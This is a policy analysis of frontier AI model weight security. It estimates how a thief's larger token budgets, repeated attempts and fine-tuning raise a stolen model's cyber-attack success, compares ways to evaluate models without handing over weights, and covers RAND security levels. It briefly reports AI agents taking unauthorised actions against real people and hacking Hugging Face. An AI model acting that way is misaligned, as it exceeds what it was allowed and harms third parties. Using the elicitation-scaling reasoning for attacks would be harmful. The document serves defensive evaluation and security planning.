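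AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete it. The network had no defenders looking for intruders, so these results are better evidence of what models can do unopposed than of what they could do against a well-run company.

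AISI also measures the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI also found that the leading models' horizon grew about 60% faster over the past year at the larger budget, so low-budget tests may increasingly understate what the models can do.

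It is tempting to extend this curve. If the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to some power a, then

a = ln(14 / 2) / ln(50 / 2.5) ≈ 0.65

Ten times as many tokens would multiply the horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5, bringing it to about 63 hours at 500 million tokens, more than a week and a half of an expert's work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so a 500-million-token attempt would cost about $425 at that price.

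Fitting the curve to two points would be a weak check on its shape, because a power law fits any two points perfectly.

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Even the 14-hour figure is therefore longer than any task AISI tested. A 63-hour task might also need a skill that the model lacks, in which case extra tokens would not help.

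Other figures from AISI lead to quite different estimates. In the cheapest successful attempts at 289 hacking and programming tasks, AISI found that the tokens needed rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, ten times more tokens would reach tasks at least ten times as long, or 140 hours and up. But this estimate is based on succeeding once, which is easier than succeeding 80% of the time. AISI's round numbers, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work, imply slower growth and a horizon of about 50 hours. The 63 hours is best treated as a rough guess in the middle of a wide range.

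AI models' hacking performance may also improve unusually well with bigger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking, then added AISI's earlier results from the 71 puzzles and The Last Ones. The combined results covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only two models took all seven. On the five new benchmarks, each model attempted each task ten times and could submit several answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model how well each answer had done.

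The table has their results for the five benchmarks. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that use the same total number of tokens. The ten count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | One long attempt vs ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% vs 65.3% |
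| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% vs 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% vs 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% vs 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% vs 78.4% |

Extra tokens still help in programming, despite the small gains. Testers already use large budgets for these benchmarks, and AISI found gains of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, probably because a model can run a program to see whether it works but can't try its medical advice on a patient. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it rests on 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

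All ten models tested on the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a thief who wants a hacking tool can expect longer attempts to help. Dangerous biology may be more like medicine in this respect, because the model can't run a laboratory experiment by itself, but the study didn't test this.

### More attempts

A thief can also start again from the beginning. The earlier formula for several holders works here too: if k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

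1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. A tester who makes ten attempts has only a 9.6% chance of seeing one.

The attempts often aren't independent. A model may fail every time for the same reason, such as not recognising the one weakness that matters. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time on average because it has a 2% chance against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. For a randomly chosen target, 100 attempts then give a 43% chance of success and 500 give just under 50%, which more attempts can't exceed.

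Attempts against a real network also affect each other, because a failed attack may alert the defenders, who can fix the flaw or block the attacker. The formula fits private work better, such as searching a copy of widely used software for flaws.

The thief also needs a way to recognise success. This is often easy in hacking, where an attack on a test machine either works or doesn't. But if 500 attempts produce 500 plausible laboratory protocols and only five work, somebody has to try them, and each trial could take weeks. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. The large gain from ten attempts on HealthBench also depends on checking, since a user without the marking scheme couldn't tell which answer was best.

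Whether it is better to run longer attempts or more of them depends on the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports tests of four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and results kept improving across that range. At the largest budgets, though, every system would have improved more from making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best than it did from using ten times as many tokens in one attempt. A thief with a lot of computing power should therefore switch at some point from extending attempts to starting new ones, provided there is a good way to pick the best one.

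### Training, tools and time

A thief can do better than simple repetition. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers attackers with a fixed amount of computing, which they can use either to improve an agent beforehand or to run it for longer. Even a small amount of computing produced substantial gains on a set of hacking puzzles. Refining the agent's instructions between rounds worked better than repeating the same attempt, so the formula above may understate the threat.

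Further training can remove refusals and, as OpenAI's worst-case study found for biology, add some ability. A thief probably couldn't match what a developer can do with its own data and computing. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the older one. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that a model can still improve noticeably late in its development.

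Tools include the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and divide up its work. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set of tools for every model, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A thief can spend months adapting the tools to one kind of target and add whatever other people publish in the meantime.

Testers may also have to work with fewer tools than an attacker would. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that AISI introduced before resuming the tests. These controls are sensible, but a thief has no reason to restrict a stolen model's internet access.

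Testers can have only a few days to test a model, as AISI's most recent test shows. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-launch version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it between 10 and 13 November 2026. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected that no public model would succeed that year. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

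The result has important caveats. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, and there was no security team to respond. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also ran the tests with the internet off. Four days were enough to show that the model could succeed under these conditions, but a failure in that time would have been only weak evidence that it couldn't.

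### Is the budget really unlimited?

A thief still has to pay for chips. Running the 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes at least 45 of them. At $4 per chip-hour, renting that many costs about $130,000 for 30 days, or $1.58 million for a year.

Suppose these chips can handle ten attempts at once, each as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy. The thief could then make about 470 attempts in 30 days, at roughly $277 each. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 37% after a month and more than 99% after a year. The figure of ten simultaneous attempts is a guess, and a real system could be several times faster or slower. A thief could also shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, so that the model fits on 12 chips. That would cut the rent to about $35,000 a month, but the chips could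 handle fewer attempts at once.

A state can easily afford this. It may have its own data centres, specialists who can judge the model's work, and particular targets it will pursue for years. It can also hide the activity better, since it doesn't have to run a stolen model on someone else's machines. A criminal group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million would run out of money in less than eight months of renting the 45 chips, even if the theft itself cost nothing.

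The group would probably stop much earlier, because it cares about the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI found that this cost falls at first as the token budget rises, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It then rises as more of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. A criminal group would do best to stop near the lowest point and move on to an easier victim, but a state that wants one particular ministry's files may keep going well past that point.

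Everyone who spends more on elicitation, including a thief, faces diminishing returns. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of benchmark points, the first extra five points might cost $10 and a later five $10,000. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared many models' benchmark scores with the tokens they used and found that performance eventually levelled off in every period. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that a model needs about 25 times more tokens to match one trained with ten times more compute, though the token counts in the paper's main example give a figure of only about 14. Either way, extra tokens can make up for a modest weakness in a model, but using them to make up for a large one is expensive.

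Some recent results fit this. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing analog circuit layouts, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra but scored 0.48 to Astra's 0.75. The thief is in a similar position to someone with an older model, because only further training can change the stolen model's limit.

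A thief's elicitation is unlimited in the sense that the developer can't cap how many tokens the thief uses or how long the thief keeps trying. The actual limit depends on the thief's money, hardware and patience, none of which the developer knows. Even so, a thief can't get every result just by spending more.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model gradually loses value because anyone can eventually download something as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open-weight models at three months on its general index of ability. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

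Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how long a stolen model stays ahead.

TechInformed reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was still well behind the newest closed models on hacking overall. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December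 2026). Moonshot had removed some hacking material from that model's training, so its general lead may overstate how far open models have caught up at hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the hacking abilities of the Astra models during 2027.

If a thief steals a model a month before its release and open models take four to seven months after release to catch up, the thief has a lead of five to eight months. After that, the stolen model still works, but an open model may be a better choice. AISI estimated that an attempt with 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' prices, and a thief would pay for chips instead, but a large old model would probably still cost more to run than a newer, more efficient one.

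Capable free models should make theft less attractive, especially to criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A group that can do this with a free model has little reason to attempt a difficult theft.

States may care less about a stolen model becoming outdated. A flaw found with the model in its first week can remain useful for years if nobody else discovers it, and files copied from a ministry are no less secret once a better model comes out. But defenders with early access to the same model may find and fix many of the same flaws, so the stolen model is most valuable before they finish.

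### What a pre-release score says about a stolen copy

If a model's success rate is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on what someone with a larger budget could achieve. AISI treats its Zero Energy results this way, saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

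A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the method the tester used. HealthBench scores barely rose with more tokens, yet ten separate attempts did much better than one. Better tools or further training could also raise scores even when the curve looks flat.

A score of zero should be interpreted with similar care. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. The zero shows that the Elite challenges are much harder for it, but a thief who made hundreds of attempts at one might still succeed.

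Testers can make their results more useful by reporting a curve, with the success rate at several budgets, instead of a single score. The slope at the end of the curve shows how much improvement probably remains. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where B is the largest budget in the test and y is the success rate in percentage points. The result is the number of points that the model would gain from ten times more tokens if the slope stayed the same. They count anything below 1 as weak remaining growth.

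AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, the model would reach 48% with 500 million tokens. Suppose a developer requires stronger protection once a model's success rate exceeds 40%. A test using 50 million tokens would find the model below that threshold, but on this trend a thief using 500 million would get it above 40%.

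The extra 18 points allow for longer attempts. They may be too many, since slopes tend to fall at very large budgets. But they don't cover repeated attempts at one target, further training or better tools, so a cautious developer would add more for those. Nobody has published a reliable way to choose how much more. Testers could narrow the range by fine-tuning the model themselves and by giving a few of the hardest tasks hundreds of attempts. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget tests, and to define the smallest budget at which a test is informative.

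The right margin depends on what the developer plans to share. If it shares a login, it can base the margin on the limits it sets for the account, and lower those limits if the model proves more capable than expected. If it shares the weights, it has to consider what a state could spend over the months when the model is still ahead. The thief in the rental example could process about 416 billion tokens in a year, roughly 470 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra used in its 12 attempts on Zero Energy.

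## Testing a model without handing over its weights

The surest way to prevent theft of the weights from a tester's site is not to send a copy there. Before a developer works out how to guard a copy at someone else's site, it should check whether the testers could get their results without one. For most tests, they probably could.

The difficulty is that both sides have secrets. A tester may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer would rather not show anyone. The developer needs to know that the tester isn't misusing that version, and the obvious way to find out is to watch the test, which reveals the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. If P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide, R_M is what it needs to know from the evaluator, and P_E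 and R_E are the same things for the evaluator, the problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. One criticism of proposals for secure testing is that most protect the developer and neglect the evaluator.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Tests it permits | What the tester reveals | What the developer reveals | What a breach would lose |
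|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a service the developer runs | Tests of ability, including long agent runs, with filters on or off | Every question | Answers, and perhaps the model's reasoning | Use of the model until the developer closes the account, and any saved answers |
| The same service with fine-tuning or internal readings | Also worst-case fine-tuning and some study of the model's internal activity | Questions, training data and usually methods | Also probabilities and internal activity, which give clues to the model's design | Also those clues, and better material for imitation |
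| Testers on the developer's premises | Potentially any | Methods, and also questions unless the machines are isolated from the developer's staff | Whatever the testers see, including documents | What a tester can remember or carry out |
| A protected environment that neither side can read alone | Any that both sides approve and the hardware can run | The outline of its code | The outline of its code | Possibly both the weights and the questions |
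| Transfer of the weights | Any that the holder's chips and skills allow | Little or nothing | The weights and the software to run them | The model, permanently |

Evaluators call access "black-box" if they see only the model's answers, "white-box" if they can examine and change everything inside it, and "grey-box" if they get something in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that black-box access can include the model's reasoning and a helpful-only version with the filters off. Testers don't need the weights for either. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

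A short testing period can limit evaluators more than not having the weights. Britain's AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three more weeks with an account would probably have taught them more than a few days with the weights, because they would have spent much of those few days getting the model to run.

A developer can give the tester deeper access through an interface, for example by showing the probability the model gives to each possible answer. The tester then doesn't have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as the width of its layers. The developer could limit this by contract, or watch for the systematic questions such an attack requires.

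*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, where testers run any analysis they like on a model without copying its weights. They could look for a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, or alter its internal activity and measure how its answers change. Testers can do most of what they could do with a copy of the weights, although the developer can usually see the testers' code.

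Tlaie and Farrell prefer testing on site because it gives the most control over who can access the weights. They think it is currently hard to arrange, since governments may see foreign testers as spies and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These problems are serious for a British institute that wants to test an American model, but much less so for an American agency.

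On-site work has already happened after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist then worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

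However, OpenAI influenced what the investigators studied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while Redwood says the scope was 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the investigation left out what OpenAI did in the days after the attack.

### One test in a protected environment

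A protected environment is meant to let each side use the other's secret without seeing it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's own operator during processing. Many people call this a secure enclave, but it differs from the weight enclave in the draft SL5 standard, which is part of a network.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

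1. The developer and the tester agree to run a test. One of them rents a machine and starts the environment. Whoever does this can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
2. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running. Each side compares it with the software it expected and sends nothing if they differ.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its secret, such as a dummy model or invented questions, so that the other can write code that fits.
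4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The tester sends in the encrypted questions and the code that asks them. Only the environment can decrypt any of this.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Either side can black out trade secrets, but a program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
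6. The environment runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two have chosen, and shuts down.

The code review matters as much as the encryption, because attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is harmless. If the tester's code copied the weights into the results, the hardware would still correctly attest to that code, so the developer has to catch the problem before approving it. Catching it is fairly easy if the only result is a score, and harder if thousands of pages of answers leave the environment.

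The developer also can't see what testers are doing. If they used an ordinary account, it could notice a rogue tester using an unrestricted model to plan a real attack. In a protected environment, it has to rely on the code it approved and on limits to what can leave the environment. This arrangement suits a fixed set of questions better than work in which testers improvise after every answer.

### What the pilots ran

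The first cross-company pilot took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and a five-row sample of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The pilot ran on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud. The tester could see the model's whole design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

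The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The two sides spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run, with everyone on the same call. If a team revised its test ten times in a day and each revision took as long to approve, approvals would take about four and a half hours.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a later prototype and a design for publishing signed test results while keeping the weights secret. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They used a protected environment on Amazon's ordinary processors, without an AI chip, and compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. The table compares this setup with running the uncompressed model on a rented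 AI chip.

| | Protected environment | Ordinary AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU, the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much. The 21.7-fold figure in the paper's summary compares ordinary processors with the AI chip, before adding the protection. At these rates, the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network would cost about $4,240 and take 460 days, even with a model this small. These estimates are somewhat high, because models read tokens faster than they write them. Most of the extra cost came from running without an AI chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with one to have an overhead as small as fivefold.

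In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the first evaluation where both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

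The pilot is an advance on the earlier test with GPT-2 and five rows of data, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google couldn't replace all its proprietary code in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the agreed list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matches the published source. The claimed slowdown of less than 5% comes from Nvidia, not from measurements in the pilot.

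The method also assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this case, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and checked the attestation, so the testers relied heavily on the company they were hiding their questions from. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would reduce this reliance, but Google would then have to put its weights on another company's machines.

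Size is the main obstacle to testing a pre-release model this way. The Gemini test ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example needs at least 45 such chips. Trask and colleagues next plan to spread a protected test over many chips. This creates new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal details of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for significant efficiency improvements before such tests are practical for leading models.

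Solving these problems may mostly take engineering and money. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on them, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and developers could easily afford more. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked this kind of hardware protection fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

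### The case for transferring the weights

The best argument for transfer is probably still that it keeps secret test questions off the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, partly because they couldn't rule out a leak through the company's servers. Such leaks are common enough to worry about. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions.

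The tester can replace ordinary questions after each use, so a leak does little harm. The tester can run questions that must stay secret on isolated machines at the developer's site or in a protected environment, without receiving a readable copy of the weights. Developers seem to have resisted handing over weights for this purpose so far. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

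Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, is harder to do remotely. A researcher may want to try hundreds of small ideas in a day and look at the raw data each time, and sending that data out would undermine any cap on outbound traffic. The researcher can instead travel to where the weights are kept. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for such work, mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Hosting a researcher requires the developer to provide a desk and some supervision, and the researcher gives up some privacy, since the developer can see what they are trying.

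Of the arguments for handing over the weights, independence is the hardest to answer, because testers who depend on voluntary access have little bargaining power over a developer that hosts the test. A contract or a law could set how long testers have access and which version they test, and guarantee their right to publish, but an agency might reasonably prefer not to rely on a court to enforce those terms during a dispute.

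Even so, a tester who receives the model is less independent than it seems. The developer still chooses which file to send, and the tester probably needs the developer's software and advice to get good results. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Testers who work without the developer's help may therefore miss such behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules for mandatory testing could significantly compromise the model's security.

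The last argument for handing over the weights is that a developer who keeps them could swap in a tamer model for the test. Volkswagen's cars cheated in a similar way, by detecting emissions tests and running more cleanly during them. An AI developer could do this more simply, because it usually knows when a test is happening. A tester who has the weights at least knows that the model didn't change during the test.

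The tester can't tell from the file alone what the public gets later. It could regenerate some public answers and compare them with the originals, as in the verification method for catching hidden data, but only if the developer shared the random seeds and full prompts.

A hash, a short number calculated from a file, would work better. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hardware signs a statement linking the tested model's hash to its test results, and a public log stores the statement. When a customer later uses the model, the protected environment loads only a file whose hash matches the one in the statement.

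This requires the developer to run its public service in protected environments too, which would be a big change. A less demanding option is for an outside auditor to record the hash during the test and check it again on the developer's servers after release. Developers also make legitimate changes to models, such as compressing them, and each change produces a new hash that someone has to explain. It may also become possible to detect changed weights by querying the public model, but the limits of such methods are still unclear.

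### A cyber test with classified tasks

Suppose an American agency wants to test the 1.8-trillion-weight model for 30 days before its release. It has 20 classified hacking tasks, based on weaknesses in real government systems. It wants the model to attempt each task ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and then to fine-tune the model and see how much better it gets. Its staff have to read the full records, because they can't learn from a score alone why the model failed.

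| Arrangement | Hides the tasks from the developer | Can run long tests on this model now | Allows fine-tuning | Avoids an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Service with deeper access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated machines on the developer's premises | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected environment | Yes, if the hardware holds | No | In principle | Only if it runs on the developer's machines |
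| Transfer | Yes | Only if the agency has the chips | Yes | No |

Isolated machines on the developer's premises look like the best choice. The developer would set aside a locked room and a cluster with no outside connection, and load the model onto the cluster. Agency staff would bring in the tasks and the simulated networks, then run everything and read the records there. The developer would need a few engineers with security clearances for repairs. Only scores and short passages would leave the room, after the agency had checked them for secrets and the developer had checked them for anything that could carry weights.

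Computing power is another reason for this arrangement. The first round could use up to 20 × 10 × 100 million tokens, or 20 billion. By the earlier estimate, the minimum set of 45 chips processes about 416 billion tokens a year, so the round would take about 17.5 days. Repeating it after fine-tuning would bring the total to 35 days, which is too long even without counting the time needed to install the model and fix broken tests. An agency with its own small cluster would have to cut the test short, whereas the developer could probably assign several times as many chips for a month.

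The agency could reduce the classified part further by doing most of its preparation through an ordinary account. It could use unclassified tasks of similar difficulty to build its tools and measure how quickly results improve with more tokens. Then it would need the locked room only for secret questions.

Under this arrangement, the developer no longer has to trust the agency to erase several terabytes of weights on day 30, but the agency has to make sure that none of its tasks stay behind on the cluster. The tasks might fill only a few megabytes, which would make them much easier to hide or overlook than the weights. The agency should therefore keep or destroy every disk from the cluster. If it destroys them on site while the developer watches, the developer would lose some hardware but no secrets.

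Some tasks may be too sensitive to run in any company's building, such as using an unrepaired flaw in another country's military network. A developer may also have no site that the government would approve for classified work. A protected environment could eventually solve the first problem, but for now the agency would have to drop those tasks or ask for a copy of the weights. Any copy should go to a single site and be used only for those tasks.

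## Layered defences around a shared copy

An agency that has a copy of the weights must guard it until every disk holding it has been wiped or destroyed. No single protection is reliable enough against a capable attacker, so security engineers layer several different ones, which they call defence in depth. A thief who steals a password still has to get into a locked room or decrypt a disk. Engineers also harden each system by removing anything an attacker could use and the owner doesn't need, such as old accounts, unused programs and working USB ports.

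### The five security levels

RAND sorts protections for weights into five security levels, one for each of its grades of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic encryption, a log of who opened the weights, software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Lone professionals, and groups that aren't after this target in particular (OC2) | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for logging in, break-in tests by outsiders |
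| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights even by staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by capable states (OC4) | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, no phones nearby, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation from other networks, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight independent layers |

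The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

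Many holders would struggle with the staffing alone. RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5% of the organisation's headcount if that is more. At SL4 it expects about 100, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking. CAISI presumably has no such team, so a copy for its tests would be safer at a larger agency that has one.

Sharing is also hard to reconcile with RAND's security levels. SL3 allows no third-party service to access the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to all third parties. But RAND's list of settings that need protection includes a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. The sensible reading is probably that an organisation holding a copy must take on the developer's duties and at least match the developer's security level.

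### What developers and regulators have promised

For now, matching the developer's security would give little protection against a state. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from early December, says security assessments put both companies at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques. It also maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

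Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These have to include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which roughly corresponds to SL3. But the code is for companies that provide models, so it doesn't set a security level for a government that receives a copy.

No public American rule sets a security level either. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, noted that the White House order left the safeguards for model weights to the implementation process. The resulting framework may well name a security level, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

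A private partner is in much the same position, except that a developer can more easily write a level into a contract with a company than impose one on the NSA.

### Why the layers have to be independent

Suppose a copy sits behind three protections, and a particular attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If the protections fail independently, the attacker gets past all three 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that one administrator account can switch off all three, and the attacker has a 2% chance of taking it over. The chance of a break-in becomes

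P = s + (1 − s) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

where s is the chance of taking over the account and each f is the chance that one protection fails. With these numbers,

P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

The account makes a break-in about 21 times as likely. Adding five more protections under the same account would reduce the risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%, because nearly all of that risk comes from the account.

Separation of duties is a much better fix. The holder can replace the shared account with three, each run by a different person and able to switch off only one protection. Each protection then fails 11.8% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.98), and all three fail together only 0.16% of the time. An attacker has more accounts to target, but stealing one no longer switches off all three protections.

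A two-person rule has a similar effect. If the shared account needs two people to approve every action, and the attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of them, the total falls to 0.14%. But the two may sit next to each other and fall for the same trick. If an attacker who has compromised the first person can compromise the second half the time, the total falls only to 1.1%.

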